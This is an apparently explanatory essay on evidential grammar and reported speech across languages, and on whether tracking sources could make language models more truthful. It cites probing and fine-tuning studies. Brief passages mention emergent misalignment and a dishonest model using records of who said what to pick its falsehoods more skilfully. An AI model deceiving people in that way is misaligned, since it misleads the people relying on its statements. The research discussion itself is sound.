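# Evidentiality and source attribution as a foundation for truthful language models

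## What are evidentials, and how do they differ from expressions of certainty?

Evidentiality is the marking of how a speaker knows something, such as by seeing it happen, inferring it from traces, or hearing about it from someone else. A word or grammatical marker that shows this is called an evidential. English speakers use optional words, such as "reportedly" and "apparently". In other languages, including Turkish and the Quechua languages of the Andes, evidentials are part of the grammar, as tense is in English. The anthropologist Franz Boas described such marking in 1911 in a sketch of Kwakiutl, a language of the Pacific coast of Canada, and the linguist Roman Jakobson introduced the label "evidential" in 1957.

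The study of evidentials has recently become relevant to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from vast amounts of text in which people assert things, quote each other, pass on rumours, lie and write novels. Researchers do not yet know whether a model keeps track of who asserted a claim and on what grounds, or whether doing so would make it more truthful. Linguists have already developed much of the vocabulary for asking these questions.

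### The kinds of source

In *Speech reports*, Anand and Korotkova summarise Thomas Willett's 1988 typology, based on a sample of 32 languages. Willett's main division is between direct and indirect evidence. Direct evidence comes through the senses, and some grammars separate sight from hearing or from the other senses. Indirect evidence comes from inference (from observable results, or from reasoning alone) or from hearsay, which can be secondhand, thirdhand or folklore.

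The linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald's classification is similar but draws on many more grammars, covering about 700 languages by the time of *Evidentials* (Aikhenvald, 2015). It has six recurring meanings. Two are sensory, one for sight and one centred on hearing that usually extends to smell and taste. Two are inferential, one for inference from something visible and one for assumption from reasoning or general knowledge. The last two cover hearsay, and the difference between them matters for attribution, which links a claim to the person or document that made it. A "reported" marker shows only that somebody told the speaker, while a "quotative" marker accompanies an explicit mention of who it was.

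Few languages separate all of these. Many have a single marker for reports and leave everything else unmarked. The only five-way system that Aikhenvald found in more than one language distinguishes visual, other sensory, inferred, assumed and reported information. Aikhenvald and Dixon (2014), in *The Grammar of Knowledge*, illustrate it with the sentence "José is playing football" in Tariana, an Arawak language of north-west Amazonia. A speaker who sees the game ends the verb with *-naka*, and one who only hears it uses *-mahka*. A speaker who infers it because José's boots and the ball are missing from the house uses *-nihka*. One who assumes it because it is Sunday, José is out, and he usually plays on Sundays uses *-sika*. A speaker who was told by someone else uses *-pidaka*.

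Some grammars can express more detail about how information reached the speaker. In Yongning Na, a Tibeto-Burman language, a speaker can stack two markers to show that they have inferred that someone is saying it is raining. Tariana speakers can put a separate tense on the reported marker, so that "she will return, reportedly" also shows whether they heard the news recently or long ago.

The category names are less settled than these lists suggest. Keinänen compared grammars of 51 languages with at least three evidential categories, and warns that differing terms can hide both similarities and differences between the categories.

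### Two examples: Eastern Pomo and Turkish

Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, has four evidential suffixes. Each can go on the verb meaning "burned" without changing the event described.

| Suffix | Form | How the speaker knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *-ink'e* (non-visual sensory) | *pʰa·békʰ-ink'e*, "burned" | felt the sensation |
| *-ine* (inferential) | *pʰa·bék-ine*, "must have burned" | saw circumstantial evidence |
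| *-·le* (hearsay) | *pʰa·békʰ-·le*, "burned, they say" | heard it from someone |
| *-ya* (direct knowledge) | *pʰa·bék-a*, "burned" | has direct evidence, probably visual |

In English, two of the four are both translated as just "burned", so the difference between feeling a burn and seeing one is lost unless the translator adds a clause.

Turkish has a smaller contrast, between two past-tense suffixes. Linguists write them -DI and -mIş, with capitals for the sounds that change to fit the rest of the word. *Geldi* means "came". *Gelmiş* also means "came", but shows that the speaker has the information indirectly, as in "came, I gather" or "came, I hear". The suffix does not distinguish inference from hearsay. The source of hearsay has to be linguistic communication, but it can be written as well as spoken. In Anand and Korotkova's example, someone who has read in an encyclopedia that there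 are whales in California uses the same marker to pass it on.

Linguists disagree about what the other suffix, -DI, means. On one view it is a direct evidential, so a speaker who says *geldi* presents the arrival as something they witnessed. Hearers do often take it that way. On the rival view -DI marks only past tense, and hearers get the impression of witnessing because the speaker could have used -mIş for indirect information and, by not using it, presumably had better evidence.

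Aikhenvald and Dixon describe Turkic languages in general as having one form for non-firsthand information and another that is neutral about source. They add that neutral forms tend to be read as firsthand by default, and report that this often happens in Tatar, a relative of Turkish. Ordinary Turkish usage also suggests that -DI is neutral. Newspapers use it in headlines about events that no reporter saw, and speakers use it for settled facts of history from before they were born. Headlines are weak evidence, since they follow their own conventions everywhere (English headlines put past events in the present tense). The historical facts are harder to reconcile with the view that -DI marks direct evidence. Defenders of that view can reply that -DI suits knowledge a speaker has fully absorbed, but then the suffix would mark something closer to confidence than to perception.

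So the neutral analysis seems better, as long as it includes a strong default reading. This matters for an experiment described later, which compares Turkish speakers with language models. If -DI is a plain past tense, a model that uses it for something it was told may have chosen a misleading form, but it has not made a grammatical error.

### Obligatory markers and optional words

In a language with obligatory evidentials, a sentence without one is ungrammatical or makes the speaker sound incompetent. Aikhenvald and Dixon, drawing on grammars of some 600 languages, estimate that "perhaps a quarter" of the world's languages are of this kind. Anand and Korotkova cite a much higher count by Ferdinand de Haan, 237 of 414 languages (57 percent). Aikhenvald and Dixon's figure covers languages where speakers have to mark the source of their information, while de Haan's includes any language with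 a dedicated grammatical means of marking it, which probably explains the gap. Neither figure comes from a random sample of languages.

English has no such system, but it has plenty of words that do similar work. Peterson and Sauerland (2010), in *Evidence from Evidentials*, set several of them on the same sentence about rain:

- "Apparently, it's raining" suits someone who has just watched a person come in with a wet umbrella.
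- "Reportedly, it's raining" suits someone who has only been told.
- "It must be raining" suits someone who looks at a wet street and draws the conclusion.
- "I hear that it's raining" is ambiguous. The speaker may be listening to rain on the roof or repeating what a friend said.

Aikhenvald objects to calling such words evidentials, and compares it to calling "today" and "tomorrow" a kind of tense. This is a fair complaint for a grammarian, because grammatical evidentials form a small closed set, whereas English speakers can keep inventing phrases like "a friend of mine swears that". But language models learn heavily from English, so the wider sense, which covers words as well as grammatical markers, is more useful for studying them.

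The most important difference here is whether people can tell that a marker is missing. If a Tariana speaker drops an evidential, listeners notice that something is wrong with the sentence. But if an English writer shortens "Reportedly, the minister resigned" to "The minister resigned", the sentence is still grammatical, and readers can't tell from it that there was ever a hedge. It has become a plain assertion, a claim the writer puts forward as true on their own account. Boas wrote that "we could read our newspapers with much greater satisfaction" if English required reporters to distinguish experience, inference and hearsay.

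### Evidence, commitment and truth

Evidentials mark the source of a claim, which is separate from how certain the speaker is about it. They sometimes also work as a scale of confidence, with "I saw it" at the top and "I heard it" at the bottom.

*Epistemic Meaning* (Boye, 2012) gives the clearest framework for distinguishing evidentials from expressions of certainty. It treats meanings to do with knowledge as a single domain with two parts: epistemic justification, which is the source of the information, and epistemic support, which is the degree of certainty. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) renames these "evidence" and "commitment". Evidence is direct or indirect. Commitment is how far the speaker vouches for the truth of the claim, and it runs on a continuous scale that Boye divides into full, partial and neutral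 support.

Whether a claim is true depends on the world, not on the speaker's grounds or confidence. In the table below, every speaker addresses the same claim, that the bridge is closed, and each later row differs from the first in one respect.

| What the speaker says | Evidence | Commitment | The bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Maria told me the bridge is closed, and I'm sure it is." | report | full | closed |
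| "I'm looking at the bridge. It's closed, I'm sure of it." | perception | full | closed |
| "Maria told me the bridge is closed. I've no idea whether it is." | report | neutral | closed |
| "Maria told me the bridge is closed, and I'm sure it is." | report | full | reopened an hour ago |

The last speaker has described the source correctly, is sincere, and is wrong.

Some grammars mark evidence and certainty separately. In Matses, a Panoan language of the Amazon, a speaker who finds a dead man with no visible natural cause of death can state that a shaman killed him, using an ending for inference from visible results. Someone who has not seen the body uses a different ending, for conjecture. According to Aikhenvald and Dixon, neither ending implies any doubt. A Matses speaker who is unsure adds another suffix to express doubt.

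Other markers do mix evidence with certainty. An Estonian speaker who uses the reported evidential to say that someone is a doctor casts some doubt on the person's qualifications. The equivalent marker in Shipibo-Konibo, a language of Peru, does not imply doubt. Languages differ in how far speakers must stand behind the reports they pass on, which the next section discusses. Mixed markers also fit Boye's framework. In a review of *Epistemic Meaning*, LaBarge (2013) notes that Boye found expressions in West Greenlandic and in Slave, a language of northern Canada, that combine indirect evidence with partial commitment.

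The English word "must" can express both a kind of evidence and a degree of certainty. Peterson and Sauerland list it among the evidentials because it signals an inference, while Li and colleagues group it with "may" as a way of expressing degrees of certainty. Both classifications are reasonable, since a speaker who says "It must be raining" shows that they inferred the rain and that they see no serious alternative. This complicates testing a language model, because a model that chooses "must" correctly might be tracking the kind of evidence, the strength of the conclusion, or both.

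Aikhenvald does not accept Boye's way of joining evidence and certainty in one domain. She holds that evidentiality is a grammatical category in its own right, and she lists the idea that evidentials provide "justification" for a statement among common misconceptions about them. Boye uses the same word for the evidence half of the domain. They disagree less than this suggests, because Aikhenvald's main criticism is of the view that evidentials are a subtype of modality (the family of meanings that includes possibility and necessity), which Boye does not hold. Both linguists distinguish source from certainty, and the study of language models needs only that distinction from their work.

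*Expanding the Boundaries of Epistemicity* (Grzech and Bergqvist, 2025) presents a different challenge. The collection treats evidentials as pointing words, a little like "here" or "you", that indicate who holds a piece of knowledge. If that is right, linguists cannot determine a marker's meaning from isolated sentences like the ones above, and have to look at who is talking to whom.

Evidentials do not keep people honest. A language with obligatory evidentials requires speakers to mark their kind of source as well as state the content, and Aikhenvald and Dixon point out that a speaker can lie about either one. Someone who has heard that a man is alive can say "He is dead" with the reported marker, which gives the right kind of source for false content. They can also say "He is alive" with the visual marker, which is true in content but false about the source.

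### Some basics of language models

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on text, which they first cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. This procedure does not directly take truth into account, so the model is trained to predict sentences from a conspiracy website in the same way as sentences from an encyclopedia.

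A trained model can draw on information from its context and from its parametric knowledge. The context is the text it receives when answering, such as the user's question, an attached document or earlier conversation. Parametric knowledge is what the model can recall from its weights. If a user asks for the capital of Mongolia and attaches nothing, the answer comes from parametric knowledge, but if the user pastes in a news article and asks who resigned, the answer can come from the context. A claim from the context is easier to trace because the article is available to cite, while the weights contain no ready list of the documents that contributed to a given answer.

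Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, and researchers use it to teach a model new claims under controlled conditions and see what it does with them.

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen before, the activations contain information about that property or something that goes along with it. The model may still not use that information when it writes its answer.

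## How do people treat claims they have only heard from others?

A person who passes on a claim may believe it, doubt it or know it is false, and their wording only partly shows which. If Sara says she has quit her job, for example, an English-speaking colleague has several ways to tell someone else.

| Form | Example | Main point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct quotation | Sara said, "I quit." | Sara's words or the resignation, depending on the conversation |
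| Indirect speech | Sara said that she quit. | Sara's statement or the resignation, depending on the conversation |
| Parenthetical report | She quit, Sara told me. | the resignation |
| Hearsay adverb | Reportedly, she quit. | the resignation |

Someone who quotes another person vouches for that person's words, and someone who uses indirect speech vouches for roughly what the person meant. Neither has to agree with the claim. Indirect speech is especially flexible, since it can explain something whether or not the reported claim is true. "Henry said that she did all the work" can explain why Louise is tired, if the speaker is relying on Henry being right. "Henry said that he did all the work" can explain why Louise is upset, probably because Henry is wrong.

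The parenthetical form has less of this freedom. Koev argues in *Parentheticality, Assertion Strength, and Polarity* that a sentence like "She quit, Sara told me" makes a main assertion, that she quit, and a secondary one, that Sara said so, which serves as evidence for the first. The strength of the main assertion depends on that evidence. Koev asked ten American English speakers to compare "Jack is a bad father, Jill claimed" with the same sentence ending in "Jill discovered". Nine thought the second version made it more likely that Jack was a bad father, and one saw no difference. The sample is tiny, but the result is hardly surprising.

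Koev models the hearer's side with a rule from probability theory called Jeffrey conditionalization, which covers evidence that is itself uncertain. If *p* is the reported claim, *q* is the evidence for it (here, that Jill said it) and θ is how certain *q* is, then

new probability of *p* = θ × P(*p* if *q*) + (1 − θ) × P(*p* if not *q*).

Suppose someone reports that Jill said Jack is a bad father. The hearer might be 90 percent sure that Jill said it, and think the claim 80 percent likely to be true if she did and 30 percent likely if she didn't. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. This calculation separates doubt about whether Jill said it from doubt about whether she is right. If the reporter just says that Jack is a bad father, without mentioning Jill, the hearer can no longer separate the two.

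Grammatical evidentials usually keep even less of the original conversation than the English forms do. Bary and Maier (2021), in *The landscape of speech reporting*, classify reports partly by whether they describe a particular act of speaking. Direct and indirect speech do, so a reporter can add that Juan whispered it two days ago. The Dutch reportative verb *schijnen* doesn't allow such details, and it can't be used to say where a belief came from. "Someone told me that Mary is ill" is a good answer to "What makes you think that Mary is ill?", but the Dutch equivalent of "She is ill, reportedly" is not a good answer, even though it implies that somebody said so.

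Hearers also find it hard to dispute the reportative part. If someone says "She said that she was innocent", a listener can object that she would never say that. But in Gitksan, a language of British Columbia, a listener who answers a reportative sentence about John going fishing with "That's not true" is denying only that he went fishing. Many linguists conclude that an evidential adds background information that is not up for discussion. Korotkova's simpler explanation, in *Heterogeneity and uniformity in the evidential domain* (2016), is that people are rarely in a position to tell someone else what they have or haven't heard.

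### Reporting a claim and then denying it

The best-known evidence on what speakers commit themselves to when they report a claim comes from Cuzco Quechua, a language of Peru. Its reportative, the ending *-si* or *-s*, marks a claim as heard from others. In *The discourse commitments of illocutionary reportatives*, Faller (2019) discusses a speaker who says "They left me money" with this ending and continues, "But no, they didn't leave me one sol." Quechua speakers do not hear this as a contradiction. So the speaker has not asserted that anyone left money, since nobody can coherently assert something and immediately deny it.

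As in Quechua, speakers of many other languages can report a claim and then deny it. AnderBois (2014), in *On the exceptional status of reportative evidentials*, collects examples from more than 20 languages, including Estonian, Tagalog and Finnish. Sharf, in *Parenthetical say as a window into sincerity and commitment*, points out that an English speaker can say "The house was in New York, they say" and then add that they saw the deed and the house was in Boston. Without "they say", the addition sounds incoherent.

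Other kinds of evidential do not allow this. A Quechua speaker who uses the marker for conjecture to say that the keys are in their backpack can't then deny it. A likely reason for the difference is that a report involves another person, and the speaker can attribute the claim to them without endorsing it. The weakness of hearsay as evidence is a less likely explanation, because conjecture is weak too and hearsay can be strong. In AnderBois's example, the question is whether Maribel wants to go to São Paulo this summer, and her own word is better evidence than anything an observer could see.

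Some experimental evidence suggests that hearsay markers lower a speaker's commitment to a claim. Yates, Bary and colleagues (2025), in *Evidentiality and Speaker Commitment*, recorded activity in the frowning muscle of 57 Dutch speakers as they read short scenes. In one, Nora says "Tom is a bachelor. But he is married." Readers frowned more at this than at a version where Nora begins with "I hear that Tom is a bachelor". The difference was not large (p = .036), and readers still frowned more at the hearsay version than at a consistent story, perhaps because Nora gives no sign of changing her mind. AnderBois notes that speakers who deny a report usually add a word like "actually" or "really", which the Dutch sentences lacked. Placing "I hear" before or after the claim made no measurable difference.

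Speakers can deny a report, but they mostly don't, and their listeners treat the content as information. In one of Faller's examples, from a radio programme, someone asks a mother where her child is. She answers with the reportative that he is in San Salvador, and the conversation moves on. In another, a woman uses the reportative to tell her husband that some traders have brought alcohol, balsam and arnica, and asks him to go and buy them. He agrees, though neither of them has seen the goods.

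To explain this, Faller borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the animator, who produces the words, and the principal, whose position the words express. In an ordinary assertion one person is both, but the Quechua reportative separates the two roles, so the commitment belongs to the principal. But people are expected to object promptly when they disagree, so an animator who passes on a claim without objecting seems to be proposing it for the common ground, which is what everyone in the conversation accepts. I think this also describes English, where "I hear the bridge is closed" normally works as a warning about the bridge.

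### Two analyses of the reportative

Linguists disagree about how the reportative leaves the speaker uncommitted. Some analyse evidentials as modals, like "must" or "might". In the original version of this view, a sentence with an evidential means that the claim is true in every situation compatible with what the speaker knows. That can't work for Quechua, where someone who knows that nobody left them any money can still use the reportative with "they left me money". A later version replaces what the speaker knows with the content of the report, so the sentence means roughly "according to what people say, they left me money". The speaker can then deny the claim. But if this version were right, the existence of the report could be the main point of the sentence, and in Quechua it never is.

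The other group holds that the marker changes the speech act (what the speaker is doing with the sentence) but not the claim itself. In Faller's early work, the reportative turns an assertion into a "presentation", in which the speaker puts a claim forward without expressing belief in it. The best evidence comes from questions. When Faller asked a consultant's mother-in-law how she was and got no reply, the consultant repeated "How are you?" with the reportative attached. The question contained no claim for the marker to modify, so the marker indicated that the question came from Faller.

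Both analyses explain the denials better than the mother's answer on the radio, which she means to be believed. Faller's 2019 account fills this gap by adding the expectation of prompt disagreement. AnderBois instead treats a reportative sentence as an ordinary assertion, which context can shift to the original speaker's point of view. This explains why the pattern appears in so many unrelated languages. Faller objects that AnderBois has to allow assertions without commitment, which gives up much of what "assertion" normally means.

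St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia, may be an exception to the pattern. Lisa Matthewson, Henry Davis and Hotze Rullmann analyse its evidentials as modals and report that its speakers do not accept such denials. AnderBois disputes that this is a real difference between languages. Korotkova finds that the modal and speech-act theories make very similar predictions, so more examples of denial are unlikely to show which theory is right.

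Languages may still differ in what hearers infer from a reportative. Cuzco Quechua speakers must use it whenever a report is their only evidence, however sure they are, so it is a weak sign of doubt. Faller suggests that where the marker is optional, including it may signal some distance from the claim. People often leave it out. In a corpus of social media posts, *Evidence type and trustworthiness* (2025) found a strong correlation between reported evidence and bare assertion, meaning that people often stated as plain fact what they had learned from someone else.

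### "Knows that" and "says that"

The choice of verb also affects whether a listener takes a claim as true. "Kim knows that the bridge is closed" can only be true if the bridge is closed, while "Kim says that the bridge is closed" can be true either way. Linguists call verbs like "know" factive and verbs like "say" and "think" non-factive. A sentence with a factive verb normally still implies the claim when it is negated or turned into a question, which linguists call projection. *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?*, by Jiang and de Marneffe, has an example as its title. Someone who asks that question seems to believe that Florence is packed, but someone who asks "Do you think that Florence is packed with visitors?" does not.

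Readers do not draw a sharp line between factive and non-factive verbs. *The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) collected 1,200 passages of natural English. In the last sentence of each, a verb introduces a claim, and both fall inside a question, a negation, a conditional or a modal such as "might". Readers rated how committed the writer or speaker was to the claim. Ratings were higher on average for factive verbs, but the two groups overlapped, and readers sometimes judged the writer or speaker to be committed to a claim under a non-factive verb. Six later experiments on such verbs also found little support for a sharp division.

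Context accounts for some of the overlap. Tonhauser (2020) lists several influences, including whether the embedded claim is the main point and how credible the people involved are. Readers' prior beliefs also matter. Readers are more likely to think that a speaker believes "Julian dances salsa" if they know Julian is Cuban than if they know he is German.

The CommitmentBank ratings concern what the speaker believes, not whether readers accept the claim. In 2019, Alexis Ross and Ellie Pavlick came closer to measuring acceptance by asking people whether the embedded claim followed from the sentence, using 1,500 sentence pairs covering 137 verbs. People broadly respected the differences between verbs, but leaned towards treating the claims as true. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) describes this as a tendency to judge the embedded claim true whether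 or not the verb guarantees it, so that "Someone believed that something happened" tends to suggest that it happened.

This is a logical mistake but often a sensible guess, because most of what people report to each other is probably true, and a reporter who knew a claim was false would usually say so. The rating task may also exaggerate the habit, because participants read isolated sentences about strangers and have no reason to be suspicious.

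Readers pay some attention to the kind of source. In a questionnaire on Chinese sentences, readers rated their certainty about events on a five-point scale. They were more certain of events the writer presented as seen than of hearsay. They were more certain of inferences than of claims with a quoted source, and least certain of hearsay with no quoted source. Their certainty also depended on how much detail the sentence gave, whether more than one source supported it, and how it related to their own political and social beliefs.

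### Does obligatory marking improve memory for sources?

Someone who accepts a claim may later need to remember where it came from. Psychologists call this source monitoring, and the standard account is a 1993 framework by Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay. On their account, people work out a memory's source from what the memory is like, because memories do not generally come with a source label. For example, someone who remembers that a bridge is closed probably saw it if they can picture the barrier, heard it from Maria if they recall her voice, or inferred it if they recall puzzling over the empty road.

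People usually judge where a memory came from quickly and without noticing, though they sometimes reason it through more slowly. They make errors when a memory from one source resembles a typical memory from another. A vividly imagined event can seem like one the person saw, and two friends with similar voices and opinions are easy to mix up.

A grammar that requires speakers to mark their source might help with this. The psychologist Dan Slobin proposed that people preparing to speak do a special kind of thinking, which he called "thinking for speaking", in which they attend to the features of an event that their language makes them express. A Turkish speaker describing a past event has to choose between *-DI* and *-mIş*, so they regularly have reason to consider how they know about it, though how far they trust the source also affects the choice. If that attention leaves a trace in memory,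 Turkish speakers should be better at source monitoring than English speakers. But Slobin's idea is about the moment of speaking, so it could be right even without a lasting effect.

The evidence so far does not show that speakers of evidential languages remember sources better. In a 2007 paper, Anna Papafragou, Peggy Li, Youngon Choi and Chung-hye Han compared three- and four-year-olds learning Korean, which has evidential endings, with children of the same age learning English. They reported that the two groups reasoned about sources of information about equally well, and that the Korean children had more trouble with the meaning of the endings than with reasoning about sources. This suggests that children understand sources before they learn the markers, but it does not show whether years of using the markers would make a difference.

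Sümeyra Tosun, Jyotsna Vaid and Lisa Geraci (2013) gave adult Turkish and English speakers sentences worded as firsthand or non-firsthand information and later tested their memory for them. English speakers remembered both kinds about equally well. Turkish speakers did worse with the non-firsthand sentences, so they showed no general memory advantage, possibly because they treat the non-firsthand suffix *-mIş* as a sign that the information is less worth keeping. However, the experimenters supplied all the sentences, so the test measured memory for how a sentence presented its source, not for how participants had learned something themselves.

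Ercenur Ünal, Adrianna Pinto, Ann Bunger and Anna Papafragou (2016) tested the latter more directly. They showed Turkish and English speakers visual evidence from which they could infer that an event had happened, and later asked what they had seen. Participants often said they had seen events they had only inferred, especially when the evidence came close to showing the event itself. They still made these errors when asked specifically about the source. The pattern was the same in both languages, even though Turkish grammar marks the difference between seeing and inferring. This is the strongest evidence against a memory advantage, because the study tested the kind of confusion that the grammar ought to prevent.

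Tosun and Filipović (2022) found in *Lost in translation, apparently* that Turkish–English bilinguals also translated firsthand information more accurately than non-firsthand information, in both directions. Knowing Turkish, which has obligatory evidentials, did not stop them from losing the source when translating into English or from making more errors with non-firsthand information when translating into Turkish.

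These studies cover only two evidential languages, and the Turkish suffix does not distinguish hearsay from inference. A language like Tariana, which has five evidential markers, would be a better test of whether grammar can improve memory for sources.

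## Why might tracking sources make a language model more truthful?

People often forget where they learned something and mostly get by, but there is an argument that language models would be more truthful if they kept track of their sources. It goes like this:

1. Training text comes from honest, mistaken, fictional and deceptive speakers.
2. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting what each of them says, whether or not it is true.
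3. Predicting a speaker well requires some estimate of what kind of speaker it is, so training already gives the model a reason to keep track of speakers.
4. "S said p" can be true when p is false. A model that keeps the two apart can learn from a false statement without adopting it.
5. How strongly a statement supports p depends on who made it, how they knew, and whether they were repeating someone else.
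6. So a model that tracks sources can estimate whether p is true more accurately than one that doesn't.
7. If the model states that estimate when someone asks about p, instead of what some speaker would have said, more of its statements will be true.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed version of steps 4 to 6, and the research organisation LawZero has based a training proposal on it. The statement "source S asserted X" is true whenever S did assert X, even if X is false. A learner can therefore accept every document as a record of what somebody said, and treat the truth of X as a hidden variable to infer. This also works for text that makes no factual claim. Even if "Red is the best colour" is neither true nor false, it is either true or false that a particular person said it.

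A model trained on records of who said what could become very good at predicting assertions without learning which ones are true. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will learn to infer the facts behind the assertions, because one fact can explain many statements at once. Rain in Montreal, for example, would explain the weather report, the cancelled match and the complaints about wet shoes. They say that experiments still have to confirm this assumption.

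### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes three properties. For every statement S:

- a system is truthful if states(S) ⇒ true(S), so it says only what is true;
- it is honest if states(S) ⇒ believes(S), so it says only what it believes;
- it is "undeluded" if believes(S) ⇒ true(S), so it believes only what is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. "Belief" here loosely means whatever estimate best predicts the system's behaviour when it is working properly.

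Tracking sources mainly helps a model avoid false beliefs, which makes it more truthful if it is also honest. An honest model that has absorbed a myth will repeat it sincerely. Source tracking does much less to make a model honest, and a dishonest model can use a record of who said what to choose its falsehoods more skilfully. It does help a model be honest about how it came by a claim, because a model with no record of this has no basis for saying "I read this in the report you attached", even if the claim is true.

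### Do models already keep track of speakers?

If step 3 is right, models should learn about speakers without speaker labels. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this with a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles by three types of author. One type believed one set of propositions, another believed a different set, and the third believed both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text, with no author labels, and then fitted a probe to its activations halfway through each article. The probe identified the author type with 98 percent accuracy. But the network had no consistent account of the toy world, and one article it generated could contradict the next.

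Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) extended this idea to truth in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suggested that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model can group them into a truthful "persona". The model can then infer from a prompt whether the next speaker is likely to be truthful.

They tested Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe given only Alpaca's activations for the question predicted, better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful (an F1 score of about 65 percent). Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to factually unrelated questions from 39 to 74 percent, and fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 10 percent. Another model scored these answers. When the researchers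 scored the answers themselves, the rise was smaller, from 32 to 58 percent.

The training examples contained no facts that would help with the test questions, so fine-tuning may have changed which kind of speaker the model imitated. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Alpaca may partly have learned to disagree, since many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error.

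"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" describes small models trained on arithmetic by agents who were mostly right or mostly wrong. The models could predict how an agent would handle an unfamiliar operation, but only if some of the agents in the training data were reliable on all operations. They could not do this when each agent was right about different operations. Real experts are often like this, reliable about chemistry but wrong about nutrition, so a single truthful persona is probably too crude.

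Later work suggests that models can do this without any help from style. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small models on sequences containing two facts, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. Either both were correct or both were random. A model that works out from the first fact whether the sequence is truthful can predict the second one better. With a large number of possible answers, the saving in bits is

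H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of truthful sequences. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are truthful and only about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. Even at 99 percent, the models first memorised the facts and then, much later in training, developed activations that separated true sequences from false ones.

The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on ordinary text. The model assigned the correct completion of a factual statement 4.55 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. This fits the idea that the model detects unreliable speakers.

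Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. It comes from news articles, where two events labelled "certain-false" appear in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label marks events the article presents as not having happened. An accurate article can report that a strike did not take place, so a cluster of such events need not be a cluster of falsehoods.

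The Llama result is also a problem for the last step of the argument. After an unreliable speaker, the model became more likely to continue unreliably, which is what next-token training rewards. Tracking speakers makes a model better at imitating them, but something else has to make it state its own estimate of what is true.

Some evidence suggests that models can keep the two apart. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B played 15 historical characters, including Darwin. A probe scored falsehoods from their periods on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Fine-tuning on in-character answers made the model play its parts convincingly but raised these scores by only 0.05. The separation was imperfect, since falsehoods the character would have accepted scored as less false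 than ones the character would have rejected. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely, had a larger effect, raising the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The probe may be measuring something like plausibility instead of truth, a problem that a later section discusses.

### A worked example

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.3, and a source asserts it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. After one report, Bayes' rule gives

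P(true, given one report) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56.

Combining several reports is easier with odds. The prior odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and each independent report multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Three independent reports give odds of about 11.6, which is a probability of 0.92. But if the second and third documents are copies of the first, they add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.56.

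| Documents seen | Correct probability | If the learner ignores provenance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One report | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Three independent reports | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One report and two copies | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| One report and nine copies | 0.56 | over 0.999 |

Suppose 300 of 1,000 such claims are true. The source asserts 270 of the true ones and 210 of the false ones, and two websites copy every report. A learner that ignores where reports come from is 92 percent sure of each of these 480 claims, though 210 of them are false.

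A copy can add some evidence, as when an editor checks a story before reprinting it. A learner also often can't tell whether documents are independent. If it thinks the three documents are equally likely to be independent or copies, the right answer is 0.68, so even partial information about where documents came from is useful.

The same calculation shows what a model can learn from unreliable speakers. If a satirist is equally likely to make the claim whether it is true or false, the probability that the claim is true stays at 0.3. If a liar makes the claim with probability 0.1 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the liar's assertion lowers that probability to 0.07.

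Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, and ordinary training might favour the truth anyway. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, with nothing in the text to show which was correct. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution 59 percent of the probability, where 50 percent would mean no preference. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8 percent.

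So training mildly favoured the truth over scattered mistakes, but not over an organised falsehood. The evidence comes from small models doing arithmetic, in work by a single author, and training did slightly favour the truth over one false rule of a different design. Still, myths and propaganda are organised falsehoods, and a record of sources would help most against them.

### What grounds can a model have?

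*Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) lists direct input, retrieved documents, parametric memory, inference and unsupported generation as possible bases for a model's claim. These correspond only roughly to the human categories.

| Model's ground | Nearest human category | Where the comparison fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in context, such as a user's message | Report from someone present | The model has the exact words, but only the user's word for what they describe |
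| Retrieved document | Quotative, with a named source | The document may itself be a copy |
| Parametric knowledge | Hearsay from a forgotten source, or general knowledge | Thousands of documents may have contributed |
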